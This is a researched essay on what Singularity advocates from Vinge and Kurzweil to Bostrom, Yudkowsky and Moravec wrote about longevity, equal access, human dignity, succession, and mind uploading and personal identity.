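# What Singularity advocates have written about human welfare, human survival and the value of future minds

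## The writers, their texts and the terms they use

The Singularity is the point at which someone creates an intelligence greater than human intelligence and change starts to happen faster than people can predict. Since the 1960s, a loose group of mathematicians, engineers, novelists and philosophers has argued that it is near, usually a few decades away, and most have welcomed it. A Singularity advocate is a writer who expects the Singularity and argues that it is desirable or that people can make it so.

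Singularity advocates disagreed with one another about what would happen to the people alive at the time of the Singularity, how dangerous it would be to build minds greater than our own, and how much such minds would count morally compared with us. Several also changed their views, so the answers depend a good deal on which writer one reads, and from which year.

### Three meanings of one word

The word "singularity" is older than the movement. Nick Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* quotes a 1958 tribute to John von Neumann in which the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a talk about ever faster technical progress, which seemed to approach "some essential singularity in the history of the race". By 2007 the word covered so many ideas that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence, lost patience and sorted its users into three schools, each with a modest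 core claim and a much bolder strong claim (Yudkowsky, 2007).

The first school is accelerating change, and its best-known author is the inventor Ray Kurzweil. It holds that technological change speeds up because each advance helps produce the next, whereas people expect the coming decades to bring roughly as much change as past ones did. In the strong version, this change follows curves, typically exponential, that are smooth enough to predict the dates of future inventions, including artificial intelligence.

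Yudkowsky named the second school the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, and attributed it to Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. This school holds that human brains have produced all progress so far, and that once technology improves on those brains, the future will differ in kind from anything people have imagined. The strong version holds that nobody can know anything about a future shaped by superhuman minds, just as nobody can know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move without playing as well as Deep Blue.

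The idea of an intelligence explosion comes from a 1965 paper by the British statistician I. J. Good. He argued that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that surpassed people at all such work would also design better machines, and those would design better ones still. The strong version of the claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. The process would then produce superintelligence, a mind that greatly outperforms the best humans in nearly every field, before reaching a physical limit.

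Yudkowsky pointed out that the three core claims support one another, but the strong claims contradict one another. For example, someone might extend Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, to forecast the year 2099. On the event-horizon view, this forecaster is trying to predict what minds far better than their own will do. On the explosion view, the old trend stops applying once faster minds take over the research. A critic who says Singularity advocates claim to know the future may therefore be right about Kurzweil but wrong about Vinge.

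Vinge's position was milder than the strong claim that bears his name. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated it for two weeks on a mailing list, and Vinge replied. He reduced his thesis to two points: superhuman intelligence is a plausible result of continued technical progress, and the progress that follows would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past". This is weaker than saying it would be unknowable. He thought a very sudden takeoff was the most likely scenario. The second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers might never learn to manage the complexity of their software. The economist Robin Hanson, who had hoped for a thesis he could test, complained that Vinge's amounted to "big changes will come when we get superhumans".

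Hal Finney, a regular on the list, made another argument against the event horizon. A butterfly understands nothing about people, yet it avoids large animals, including people, and this usually keeps it safe. Humans might likewise predict a few things about posthumans, beings that descend from humans or that humans built, and whose abilities far exceed any present human's. If Finney was wrong and nobody can predict anything about posthuman behaviour, then neither the promise that posthumans will be kind to us nor the warning that they will kill us has any basis.

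### The groups

Most of these writers met through transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the present human limits of lifespan, health and ability. Its first organised group in the modern sense was the Extropians, who took their name from "extropy", a metaphorical opposite of entropy. Max More, a British immigrant to California, and Tom Bell, who wrote as Tom Morrow, published the first issue of the magazine *Extropy* in 1988. They then founded the Extropy Institute. Bostrom dates the founding to 1992, but *Next Steps* (2006), the letter in which the institute's board announced that it was closing with its mission "essentially completed", gives 1990. The early Extropians leaned libertarian, though More later replaced "spontaneous order" in their principles with "open society". Their mailing list, where the Vinge debate took place, probably mattered more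 than the institute.

Bostrom, then a philosopher at the London School of Economics, founded the second group, the World Transhumanist Association, with the British utilitarian David Pearce. In *Announcement*, Bostrom (1998) wrote that the association aimed to make transhumanism a mainstream academic discipline, and promised to publicise "the benefits, but also the risks" of the technologies. In his later history he added another motive, getting away from the "cultishness" that some critics had seen in earlier gatherings. The association had about 3,000 members in more than 100 countries when he wrote that history.

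The Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence had a narrower purpose, which was to bring about smarter-than-human AI. Yudkowsky started it with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. It took its present name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), after Singularity University, a separate organisation, acquired the institute's annual conference. MIRI (2013) explained that it wanted to avoid confusion between the two brands, and that researchers had said they could feel awkward working somewhere with a "partisan" name.

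The same people appear in several of these movements. Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Hanson all wrote to the Extropians' mailing list. This overlap is part of why the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres later treated transhumanism, singularitarianism and five other movements as a single bundle, which they named TESCREAL.

Moving in the same circles is poor evidence of sharing the same beliefs, though. Bostrom reported that some transhumanists thought the Singularity likely, while others thought that progress in AI would probably never bring any very sudden and dramatic change. He also didn't think the transhumanist programme needed a Singularity. His list of technologies that were already available or a few decades away included genetic testing of embryos, drugs for memory and mood, prosthetics and anti-ageing medicine. A person who campaigns to make these safely available to everyone is a transhumanist,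 even if they regard superintelligence as a fantasy.

Some writers on the Extropians' own list doubted claims about the Singularity. Hanson objected that computers had become vastly faster over the past century without much increase in the rate of progress. Damien Sullivan argued that the Singularity had in a sense already happened, since large firms routinely make things, such as a Boeing 747, that no single person can fully understand.

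### Who counts as a Singularitarian

"Singularitarian" has changed meaning at least twice. In *Singularitarianism*, steven0461, Trenor and Kaj_Sotala credit the word to Mark Plus. Yudkowsky inherited a definition of a Singularitarian as someone who advocated the idea that technological progress would cause a singularity in human history. He thought this too passive. In *The Singularitarian Principles*, Yudkowsky (2000) defines a Singularitarian as someone who believes that creating a greater-than-human intelligence is desirable "and works to that end", which means seeking out chances to help and making them where none exist.

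Kurzweil uses "singularitarian" far more loosely in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*. He applies it to anyone who understands the Singularity and has reflected on what it means for their own life. A reader who finished the book convinced, moved to a remote farm and spent her remaining years dreading the Singularity would fit his definition but not Yudkowsky's.

Yudkowsky also required Singularitarians to be willing to share whatever fate they expected for the majority of humanity, a condition he called globalism. Someone who hoped to be the first person to upload (transfer the working pattern of their brain to a computer) and leave everybody else behind wanted an event that would qualify as a Singularity, but Yudkowsky called that person a "posthumanist" instead. A Singularitarian could believe that the Singularity would exterminate humanity and go on to better things, as long as they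 believed it would exterminate them too. Yudkowsky's own hope in the same text was "endless growth for every human being". We can therefore infer from the label that a person worked for the Singularity, but very little about what they thought it would do to people.

The word's meaning later changed again. Transpolitica's *The Singularitarian Stance* uses it for a set of beliefs about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with at least as much common sense and general knowledge as a human. These include the beliefs that such a system will be very hard to control and that some possible outcomes are deeply harmful, so a singularitarian in this sense may spend most of their working time warning about the dangers.

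### Two kinds of extinction, four stances

"The end of humanity" can mean two things. In extinction with successors, *Homo sapiens* dies out but minds descended from humans or made by them continue. For example, people might upload one after another over two centuries and stop having biological children, until the last person with a body dies and billions of uploaded and artificial minds live on. In extinction without successors, no such minds survive. For example, an engineered virus might kill everyone in a single winter, after which the power stations would stop within weeks and every computer would shut down.

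The Osaka story is gentle, but an artificial mind that killed every human being and then pursued some goal of its own would also be a successor under the definition. The definition leaves open whether the humans consented and whether the later minds have lives worth anything. Succession is the passing of control over the future from humans to machine or posthuman minds. It differs from extinction because people might well survive it, much as chimpanzees survive in a world that humans run.

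Authors also take different attitudes to the same event, such as the one predicted in this invented sentence: "By 2200 machines will run the world and no humans will be left in it."

- Standing alone, it is a forecast. The author may be appalled.
- An author who goes on "and I can make my peace with that" accepts the outcome.
- One who goes on "and the world will be better for it" prefers it to a future in which humans remain.
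- "Which is why I am building the machines" shows an author who works for it.

Holding one of these stances does not imply holding another. A person can prefer an outcome without working for it. Someone who works for superintelligence because they believe it will save human lives is working for the Singularity, not for extinction, even if extinction follows. A person can also forecast an outcome and oppose it. MIRI, for example, now says on its website that human extinction is the default outcome of the race to build smarter-than-human AI, and calls for a halt to AI development.

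### Comparing a charge with a text

A typical charge is that "Singularitarians want machines to replace humanity." Testing it requires a passage in a named author's own words, because the group labels are too loose to support an accusation. "Want" has to match one of the four stances, and "replace" could mean succession, extinction with successors, or only that machines do most of the work. A quotation that supports only the weaker reading does not prove the stronger charge. For example, Vinge's 1993 statement that "the human era will be ended" is a forecast of the end of an era, which every human could survive.

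A book is the best single guide to an author's considered view, because it has usually gone through months of revision and an editor, and the author expects strangers to hold them to it. But the author may have softened that view to help the book sell. An essay can be nearly as good, but authors can revise online essays after publishing them. The extended *Principles*, for example, is dated 1 January 2000, with a revision date of April 2001. In one passage Yudkowsky still looks forward to the creation of the Singularity Institute, and in another he remarks that the invention of "Friendly AI" has complicated his views. Anyone who cites the whole text as his opinion on 1 January 2000 is probably wrong about part of it.

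Mailing-list posts need the most care. Bostrom, who was there, said their quality varied, "putting it mildly", but thought the best were well ahead of anything in print. In the September 1998 thread Yudkowsky, then in his teens, claimed that with a computer as powerful as a brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build a transhuman intelligence within five years. He said he believed in the Singularity because "I, personally, think I can do it." Two days later Mitchell Porter told the same list that a superintelligence would not uplift human beings. He said his method was to list the possibilities and flip a coin, but his claim looks like chilling doctrine when quoted without that explanation.

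Such posts are useful because people tell friends things they leave out of a book. A post is evidence of what one person was willing to write that day, but it cannot establish what a movement believed or what that person thought years later.

This report therefore needs to include retractions. In a strategy update of January 2024, MIRI said that its founders had set out to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible because they assumed that greater intelligence brings greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think he had been "completely wrong" about that, and around 2003 the institute turned to the problem of making such systems safe. Quoting his texts of 2000 as his present view would attribute to him the opposite of what he now believes. Quoting only the later ones would be no more honest, because he founded an organisation on the earlier belief. Official statements can hide such a change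 without saying anything false. When the institute changed its name in 2013, it told supporters that its mission "remains the same", namely to see that smarter-than-human intelligence benefits society. That may be true of a mission stated so generally, but a supporter who read only the announcement would not have learned that the institute began by trying to speed up AI.

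## What the advocates promised living people

Most of the advocates promised living people a much longer and healthier life and a better mind. They disagreed about who would provide these things and what would happen to people who refused them, though several never discussed refusal.

### The freedom to change or stay the same

Max More reworded his promise of a longer life over more than a decade. In the Extropian Principles of August 1992, which the Lifeboat Foundation has reprinted, he sought "an unlimited lifespan" and "infinite existence". By 1998 the lifespan had become "indefinite", and in the 2003 version, reprinted in the Lifeboat Foundation's *The Principles of Extropy*, it was "open-ended". The change weakened the promise, because physics may not allow an unlimited lifespan, while an open-ended one merely has no limit set in advance.

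In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1998) wrote that people should decide for themselves "in what ways to change or to stay the same", and that coercion was unacceptable even for the good of the whole. Anyone may therefore refuse every treatment, without interference, and keep the body and mind they have. A hospital cleaner who can't afford an anti-ageing therapy is as free, in this sense, as a millionaire who can. He described benevolence as a disposition to be helpful and denied that it obliged anyone to sacrifice their own interests, so nobody owes anyone treatment.

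More also wanted each person to weigh the risks of self-experimentation for themselves. This works for a memory drug, because the person who takes it suffers the side effects, but much less well for superintelligence, whose side effects would affect people who never agreed to take part.

The Transhumanist Declaration extended the promise beyond humans. *Transhumanist Principles 2.1* (Bostrom 1998), a draft of 27 March, defended the moral right of "those who so wish" to extend their capacities, but did not say whose welfare counts. Tom Morrow then objected to a line that called transhumanism politically neutral. In response, Bostrom rewrote the line three days later and added support for the well-being of all sentient beings, listing artificial intellects first, then humans, other animals and any extraterrestrials. On 8 April he announced that he had put a version online that would "have to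 do for now".

In March 2009 Humanity+, the successor to the World Transhumanist Association, adopted the current wording of *The Transhumanist Declaration*, which 22 people originally wrote (Baily, Sandberg and colleagues, 1998). The declaration still advocates the well-being of all sentience, but it now lists humans first and artificial intellects third, and "other intelligences" have replaced the extraterrestrials. It omits the remarks about the free market and political neutrality in Bostrom's proposal and adds a call for solidarity with "all people around the globe". The language about choice is softer, since the March 1998 draft asserted a "moral right" and the current wording says only that its writers "favour" wide personal choice. The scope hardly changed between the two wordings, but the later one includes more about present people.

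### Two programmes for everyone

David Pearce, who founded the World Transhumanist Association with Bostrom, promised more than either document. In *The Hedonistic Imperative*, as Bostrom summarises it, Pearce proposed to abolish suffering in humans and other animals, with drugs at first and perhaps genetic engineering later. He also wanted to redesign all sentient beings so they could experience unprecedented well-being. "Gradients of bliss" would motivate them instead of pleasure and pain. For example, a person who touched a hot stove might pull their hand away because they felt somewhat less wonderful than before.

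Unlike More, Pearce could not base this programme on individual consent, because a zebra can't accept or decline a redesigned nervous system. Somebody has to decide for it, and a person who thinks wild animals should stay as they are has no obvious way to opt out of living in the world Pearce proposes.

James Hughes, a sociologist who became the association's secretary, was more interested in who would pay. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he argued that to achieve the best posthuman future, society must make the technologies safe, make them available to everyone, and respect people's right to control their own bodies. That right protects people who decline the technologies, while safety and universal access require a state that regulates and provides them. Bostrom identified this larger role for government as the main difference between Hughes and the Extropians.

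### What the Singularity was supposed to add

Unlike the earlier promises, the one Gordon Worley made in *Singularitarian FAQ*, which he edited, requires a Singularity. The document is undated, but its earliest forecasts for a sudden takeoff run from 2005 to 2010. Worley expected general enlightenment and an end to pain and suffering, and thought people could live forever or die "after a while if they feel like it". He wanted this soon because he counted every death before the Singularity as a life it could have saved. He also thought that a Singularity attempted at the time of writing would very probably go wrong, and that research into Friendly AI would make it safer within a few years.

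Worley told frightened readers to help make the Singularity safe rather than block work on it, so that they could "continue to live Singularity free" much as before while others transcended. These readers could choose not to transcend, but they had no say over whether the Singularity happened, and their way of life depended on strangers building a superintelligence correctly.

Kurzweil's promise had a different condition, which was that people had to survive until the technology arrived. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he forecast that people would be able to live as long as they wanted, which he distinguished from living forever. He expected present-day diet, exercise and medicine to keep a careful person alive until advances in biotechnology, which would in turn keep them alive until nanotechnology provided tiny robots to repair the body from inside. He said he was taking about 250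 supplement pills a day. In 2024, the year *The Singularity Is Nearer* was published, he expected diligent people to reach "longevity escape velocity" around the early 2030s, when each passing year would bring enough medical progress to add at least a year to their remaining life expectancy.

Kurzweil's forecast relied on a sharp break with the medical trend. Life expectancy at birth in the United States rose by about one year between 2005 and 2023, whereas escape velocity would have added eighteen. This average doesn't refute his claim, which was about the most diligent people ten years later.

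Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, made a milder promise in his essay "The Gentle Singularity" (2025). He wrote that the takeoff had already started and forecast that intelligence and energy would become abundant in the 2030s. People would still love their families and swim in lakes. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that governments could consider policies they could never afford before. He expected many people to go on living much as they do now, while some chose to "plug in" to machines. All of this depended on solving the alignment problem, which means getting AI systems to do what people really want over the long term, and then on making superintelligence widely available.

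### Yudkowsky's argument for long life

These texts mostly assume that a longer life is a better one. Yudkowsky argued for it in *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism* (2007). Yudkowsky began with a six-year-old girl unconscious on a railway track and a 45-year-old man with a debilitating illness, and proceeded roughly like this:

1. It is good to save the girl and good to cure the man.
2. These are instances of a general rule, that life and health are good and death and sickness are bad.
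3. The rule does not mention age. Anyone who thinks that it reverses at some age has to say at which age, and why.
4. Nobody has given a good reason for a reversal, so it is also good to save a 95-year-old from dying of old age and to restore a sickly 120-year-old to full vigour.
5. The method doesn't matter. Saving a life with nanotechnology is as good as saving it with a stretcher.

He concluded that a healthy life of any length is desirable if it is physically possible. He did not predict whether it would be possible, and left that question entirely to experiment.

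The argument depends mostly on step 2, and a critic can accept step 1 for other reasons. Perhaps we save the girl because she has had only six years, while most people get seventy or eighty. On this view, which medical ethicists call the "fair innings" argument, the 120-year-old has had more than a fair share. But this is only a reason to put the girl first when we can't save both. It doesn't refute Yudkowsky's conclusion, because saving the 120-year-old could still be good when nobody else has to go without.

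The demand for an exact age in step 3 is weaker than it looks. Soup can have too much salt even though no single grain ruins it. Similarly, someone who believes that a life can be too long needn't name the age at which it becomes so, but they do need to say what would make it too long. The usual candidates are boredom, a slow change into a different person, and harm to other people. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't cover harm to others, since he considered one patient at a time. If judges and presidents never died, for example, each extra decade might be good for each of them but bad for everyone waiting to replace them.

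He applied the same reasoning to intelligence. If it is good to stop a brain disease from lowering a boy's IQ from 120 to 110, it should be good to raise his sister's from 110 to 120. Bostrom and the philosopher Toby Ord developed this idea into a test for bias towards the status quo. Under their test, someone who thinks that more of a trait would be bad should ask whether less would be bad too. If both changes look bad, they should explain why the present level is best.

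### Whether a very long life would stay worth living

Yudkowsky had already discussed boredom in *Singularity Fun Theory* (2002), which he later replaced with a series of essays on the website LessWrong. The worry is that a smarter mind would get bored because it sees more quickly that one problem is the same as another. A human who has solved a Rubik's Cube might find a four-dimensional version exciting, while a posthuman would consider it already solved. Yudkowsky agreed that posthumans would find human puzzles dull. But people are also bored by problems that would occupy an ape for years, and they have far more interesting problems than apes do. He inferred that each increase in intelligence makes more new problems interesting than it makes old ones dull.

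He then proposed that people could attach their feelings to this growing supply of problems. They would be rewarded for the parts of a problem as well as the whole, just as people enjoy chewing and tasting food and not only taking in calories. He rejected stimulating the pleasure centre directly as a shortcut. Even someone who tried every good meal would eventually run out of new ones.

He found altruism a harder problem, because nobody can save the life of a person they love if nobody is ever in danger. He suggested that people might still help one another reach difficult goals in elaborate games, but this help would matter only if failure made the other person unhappy. He was unsure whether a good future should preserve some unhappiness for this purpose.

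Yudkowsky claimed only to have shown that one acceptable answer exists. He had no mathematical proof that the supply of problems grows as he said, and the step from ape to human is a single example. He also called the discussion "rather shaky", because he had assumed that posthumans would keep part of the human mind indefinitely.

On this account, only minds that keep growing get endless novelty. A person who wanted to live ten thousand years with the mind they had at forty would eventually run short of new problems, so refusing enhancement might be easy for a century but unbearable after five thousand years. The philosopher Bernard Williams had made a related objection in 1973. He argued that a person whose character stays fixed will get bored of eternal life, and that one whose character changes enough to avoid boredom may no longer be the person who wanted it. Yudkowsky answered the first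 half of this objection. The second half depends on how much a person can change and still be the same person, which matters even more for uploading.

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about what people would do if technology had solved every practical problem. He distinguished a shallow version of the problem, in which machines take people's jobs, from a deep version, in which leisure becomes pointless too. Nobody would need to go to the gym if a pill gave the same fitness, and a robot might bring up children better than their parents do. He listed five things that could still make such a life good: pleasure, rich experience, activities done for their own sake, purposes that people set themselves, and the ties of culture and tradition. He examined what a good outcome would be like without predicting that we will get one.

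### Human nature and dignity

Bostrom (1998), in *What is Transhumanism?*, rejected the assumption that the human condition is fundamentally constant. Leon Kass and Francis Fukuyama, who both served on President George W. Bush's Council on Bioethics, thought something precious would be lost if the human condition changed.

Kass feared that mastery over our own biology would drain the meaning from ageing, sex, eating and work. He conceded that revulsion is not an argument, but he thought that in crucial cases it expressed a wisdom that people could not fully articulate through reason. But people have also felt revulsion at things they later accepted, such as in vitro fertilisation, which Kass himself argued against in the early 1970s. Bostrom replied in "In Defense of Posthuman Dignity" (2005) that nature's gifts include cancer, malaria and dementia, so we can't decide whether to keep something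 just because it is natural. His reply defeats a general presumption in favour of nature, but it doesn't show that nothing of value would be lost. In his history of the movement, Bostrom conceded that transhumanists should perhaps be more sensitive to the erosion of subtle values.

Fukuyama feared that enhancement could undermine political equality. He held that equal rights rest on some essential quality that all humans share, which he called Factor X. Enhancement might destroy it, and enhanced people might then claim superior rights. Bostrom answered by distinguishing dignity as the moral status that entitles a being to basic respect from dignity as a quality of being worthy or admirable, which people have in different degrees. He argued that posthumans could have both kinds, and that granting them moral status need not take it away from anybody else, just as propertied men kept their rights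 when other people gained them.

This is a good answer to the claim that posthuman and human dignity are incompatible, but a weaker one to the fear that posthumans will treat us badly. The bioethicists George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi predicted that posthumans might see ordinary people as fit for slavery or slaughter, and that ordinary people might strike first. Transhumanists replied that healthier, longer-lived people with better memories are unlikely to commit genocide. That seems right for modest genetic changes, since people of very unequal ability already mostly live together peacefully. But Bostrom did not extend this reassurance to machines. He accepted that building an entity able to destroy the human race, without thorough risk analysis and adequate safety features, could count as a crime against humanity.

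### Having enough

The environmentalist Bill McKibben argued in *Enough* (2003) that people in rich countries already have the wealth, health and lifespan they need for a good life, and that engineering more would spoil it. McKibben, who ran marathons, argued that if his parents had paid for genes that made him fast, he would no longer learn anything about himself by finishing a marathon.

Kurzweil replied that McKibben's argument ignored how much suffering remains. The reply is strong insofar as McKibben meant that technology should stop, because a parent with a dying child does not have enough. It doesn't answer his marathon example. Fun Theory comes closer, since a stronger runner could attempt a harder race and effort would still matter. But McKibben was writing about children, whose parents would choose for them before birth. More's rule that everyone decides for themselves gives no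 guidance when one person decides and another is changed. The Declaration includes "reproductive choice technologies" among the choices it favours for individuals, but does not address that difficulty.

### Who would get it

The most common objection is that the rich would get these benefits first and keep them. According to BioEdge, the British science-fiction writer Paul Graham Raven called transhumanism basically a philosophy for selfish rich men. He pointed out that technologies that greatly improve human life, such as clean water and urban sanitation, already exist.

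Kurzweil answered in 2005 that new technology is expensive only while it works badly. Mobile phones were at first unreliable and owned only by the wealthy, and they became cheap once they worked well. Raven's example of clean water does not fit this argument well. Engineers have known how to deliver clean water for more than a century, yet about two billion people still lack a safely managed supply. Phones got cheap because chips did, whereas water needs pipes, maintenance and a competent public authority. An anti-ageing pill might become cheap as phones did, but a treatment that requires a specialist clinic and years of monitoring would probably spread as slowly as clean water has. Delay would also do more harm than it did with phones, because anyone who dies before the price falls never gets the benefit.

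Bostrom gave two partial answers. First, he distinguished enhancements that help only if others lack them, such as extra height, from those that are good in themselves or also help other people, such as a stronger immune system. He wanted to promote only the second kind. This would make unequal access less harmful to those left out, but it wouldn't give them access. Second, in *Transhumanist Values*, he treated wide access as a basic condition of the whole project and said that, ideally, everybody should have the opportunity to become posthuman. That commits him to a standard critics can use to judge the outcome.

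The philosopher John Harris argued that we don't refuse kidney transplants to some patients just because we can't yet provide them for all. This is a good reason not to ban a therapy that only some people can afford, but it doesn't help the people who can't.

Hughes answered the objection most directly, because he gave government the job of regulating the technologies and making sure that everyone can get them. His answer depends on voters agreeing to pay and governments keeping control of the technology. Either could fail, but critics can at least debate it as a policy. IEET's *Transpolitica Manifesto* is somewhat vaguer. It warns that automation may increase inequality and calls for a new social contract with social, educational and economic support.

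The others mostly expressed hopes. The Declaration calls for solidarity but gives no one a duty to provide anything. Altman wanted superintelligence to be cheap, widely available and not too concentrated in any person, company or country, but he left the new social contract to emerge gradually over decades. Worley expected the Singularity to end suffering but did not explain how its benefits would reach a person with no money. Max More offered economic growth and freedom from coercion, so the hospital cleaner would have to wait for the price to fall.

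## Survival by merger or uploading

A long life in a human body was not enough for Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, because he expected machines to become far cleverer than anyone living in one. Moravec (1989), in *After Life*, an article he adapted from his book *Mind Children* (1988), complained that long life would lose much of its point if people spent it "staring stupidly at our ultra-intelligent machines". Genetic engineering would not help much, he thought, because neurons switch fewer than a thousand times a second and protein survives only in a narrow range of conditions. Moving the brain into a robot body would still leave a person with the same brain. So he asked whether a mind could leave its brain, and imagined an operation:

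1. A robot surgeon opens the skull of a fully conscious patient and lays a hand full of microscopic instruments on the brain. The instruments map the chemistry of the top few millimetres and record the signals passing between neurons.
2. The surgeon writes a program that models this layer, runs it on a computer beside the patient and gives it the same inputs as the tissue. The surgeon then adjusts the program until its signals almost perfectly match the real ones.
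3. The patient gets a button. While she holds it down, electrodes override the layer and send the program's output to the rest of her brain. She should notice no difference.
4. Once she is satisfied, the surgeon makes the connection permanent, removes the tissue and starts on the next layer.
5. Eventually the skull is empty. The surgeon lifts out the hand and the old body dies. After a moment of quiet and dark, the patient opens her eyes in a new body.

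In an earlier version, from Moravec's *Dualism Through Reductionism* (1986), the surgeon replaces clumps of about 100 neurons. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so the operation would take 27 years at one clump a second.

The button makes the story persuasive, but it can show only that the simulation works, not that anybody is having the simulated experiences. The program sends the same signals as the tissue did, so the patient would say "no difference" whether or not her experience had changed.

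### Pattern and body

Some people accept that such a machine is possible but think that the patient dies and an impostor wakes up. Moravec called their view body identity, which holds that a person is the particular matter in their body and survives only as long as that matter does. He preferred pattern identity, which holds that a person is "the pattern and the process going on in my head and body" and survives as long as that process continues, whatever keeps it going.

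Moravec compared the body and pattern views of identity using a matter transmitter, which takes a traveller apart atom by atom and sends a description to a receiver, which builds a duplicate from local atoms. The transmitter kills the traveller on the body view, but the traveller survives the trip on the pattern view. If two receivers pick up the signal, Moravec held that both duplicates are the traveller. He compared this to a sentence printed in thousands of books, which is still one sentence and survives until the last copy is gone.

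But a mind is a process as well as a message, so two running copies soon have different experiences and become different people. Moravec thought that destroying one copy the instant it arrives kills nobody, but that destroying it after a year is murder. He admitted he could not say exactly when it becomes murder. He also thought that a recent backup should comfort a person in danger, and that any remaining terror would be an instinct left over from when everyone had only one copy.

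The comparison with a sentence leaves out the individual copy. Burning one copy of a novel doesn't destroy the novel, but it does destroy that copy, and a person facing death seems to be afraid of losing the copy. Mind Matters (2025) raised a similar objection using three identical Smiths. If identity follows the pattern, all three are Smith, yet one man can't be three men in three places. A defender could reply that Smith died during the transfer and only his memories live on, but then it is hard to see why Smith would want the transfer. Moravec had already answered the objection about three men, since on his account the Smiths start as one person and soon become three. He had no good answer to why Smith would want the transfer, because the survival of Smith's pattern doesn't settle whether Smith himself would wake up.

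### What Kurzweil conceded about the copy

Kurzweil also calls himself a patternist, but in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) he is much less comfortable about copies. He based his patternism on the turnover of matter in the brain. The proteins that power synapses last about an hour, one kind of receptor lasts about five days, and he wrote that neurons replace all their molecules within a month. He concluded that, since he was still the same person as a month earlier, he must be the pattern his molecules form rather than the molecules themselves.

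Kurzweil overstated how completely the body replaces its matter, because neurons keep most of their DNA for life. A defender of body identity could therefore say that some of the original matter persists. But it would be odd if a person's identity depended on that DNA in particular, so this objection weakens Kurzweil's argument without refuting it.

He then imagined that someone scanned him in his sleep and told him in the morning that they no longer needed his old body. He would object, because the copy might have all his memories and fool everyone, but it would not be him. If someone then destroyed the original, he would die. He applied the same reasoning to cryonics, the freezing of people who have just died in the hope of reviving them later. He wrote that if revival meant rebuilding the body from new materials, the person who woke up would be someone else. He had made the concession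 about copies at least three years before the book, in Edge's *What Is Your Question?* (2002).

Gradually replacing a brain seemed different to Ray Kurzweil from copying it and destroying the original. He reasoned that people with cochlear implants are plainly still themselves, and that if surgeons replaced one small part of him after another, there would be no moment at which the old Ray disappeared. But both processes end with a new brain and no old one, so perhaps gradual replacement would kill him too. And since his body replaces its own matter all the time, perhaps he is constantly dying and being succeeded by someone very similar. He left the puzzle open in 2005 and said that his personal philosophy was still patternism. In *How to Create a Mind* (2012), he concluded that a person survives as long as their pattern continues without a break.

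Kurzweil's plans for his father, who died in 1970, go further than either case. In the chapter *Machines of Loving Grace*, the science writer Adam Becker quotes Kurzweil's plan to give an AI his father's letters, music and bills, DNA from around the grave, and the memories of people who knew him. The plan involves no brain scan and no continuity with the living man. Kurzweil accepts that one can argue the result would not be his father, yet says it might be "more like my father than my father would be, were he to live". Such a likeness might comfort Kurzweil, but it would not mean that his father had survived.

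### A hundred steps and one scan

The philosopher David Chalmers treated these cases more systematically in "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" (2010). In one of his thought experiments, surgeons replace a brain one per cent at a time.

In the first case, surgeons replace one per cent of Ana's brain each month with circuits that do the same job, so after a hundred months none of the original remains. The argument that she survives has two premises. The first is that replacing a single per cent never ends a person's life. The second is that identity carries over from step to step, so if she is the same person after every operation as she was before it, she is the same person at the end as at the beginning. The second premise is ordinary logic, so a sceptic has to attack the first. They can claim that one particular operation kills her, but it is hard to see why the 37th should if the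 36th did not. Or they can say that survival comes in degrees, and that each operation removes about a hundredth of Ana until none of her is left.

In the second procedure, the hospital scans Ana's whole brain at once, runs a copy on a computer and removes nothing. At the moment of the scan, she and the copy have exactly the same pattern. This case tests whether having Ana's pattern is enough to be Ana. It seems not to be, because Ana then goes home and eats dinner while the copy does not. Kurzweil agrees that the pattern is not enough. Moravec would say that there was one Ana at the moment of the scan and that there were two people soon afterwards.

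It is hard to accept the first procedure and reject the second. Suppose the surgeons keep the hundred pieces they removed and put them back together after the last operation. There is now a fully electronic Ana and a fully biological one, as there was after the scan. Or suppose the surgeons work faster, in ten steps of ten per cent, or two of fifty, or one of a hundred. The one-step version is a scan that destroys the original, which Kurzweil said would be the end of him. If he is right about both procedures, there must be some speed at which the surgery kills the patient. He could answer that the mind must keep running throughout, but then he has to explain why a short interruption is fatal when deep anaesthesia is not.

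Chalmers asked separately whether an upload would be conscious and whether it would be the same person. He argued that it would be conscious, using a version of the thought experiment in which a brain is gradually replaced, part by part. If the person's consciousness disappeared along the way, it would have to vanish suddenly or fade. If it vanished suddenly, one tiny replacement would have ended the person's whole inner life. If it faded, there would be a stage at which the person described a vivid sunset and reasoned perfectly well but felt almost nothing. Chalmers found both implausible. The philosopher John Searle, who denied that running a program is enough to produce a mind, had imagined something close to the second possibility, in which a patient's experience shrinks away while her behaviour stays the same. Such a case would be very strange, but that does not make it impossible.

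Chalmers gave an argument on each side of the second question. The pessimist says that the copy isn't Ana while she is alive, and that killing her can't turn it into her. The optimist says that Ana survives gradual replacement, and that speeding it up shouldn't matter. Both arguments seem reasonable, but they give opposite answers about the destructive scan. Chalmers was reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, which he called the safest form, and less sure about the other forms. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, was more sceptical, arguing that we have little reason to think a functional copy of a brain would produce similar experiences, and even less to think it would be the same self.

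### Whether the survivor would still be human

A person could survive without remaining human, so advocates also had to argue that people who merged with machines would still be human. Kurzweil did so in 2005. He expected microscopic robots in the bloodstream to connect with neurons, first for medical purposes and later to add memory and intelligence, until the non-biological part did most of the thinking. He asked his critics where they would draw the line. If a person with ten of these robots in the brain is human, what about someone with 500 million, or 650 million? He defined being human as belonging to a civilisation that seeks to extend its boundaries.

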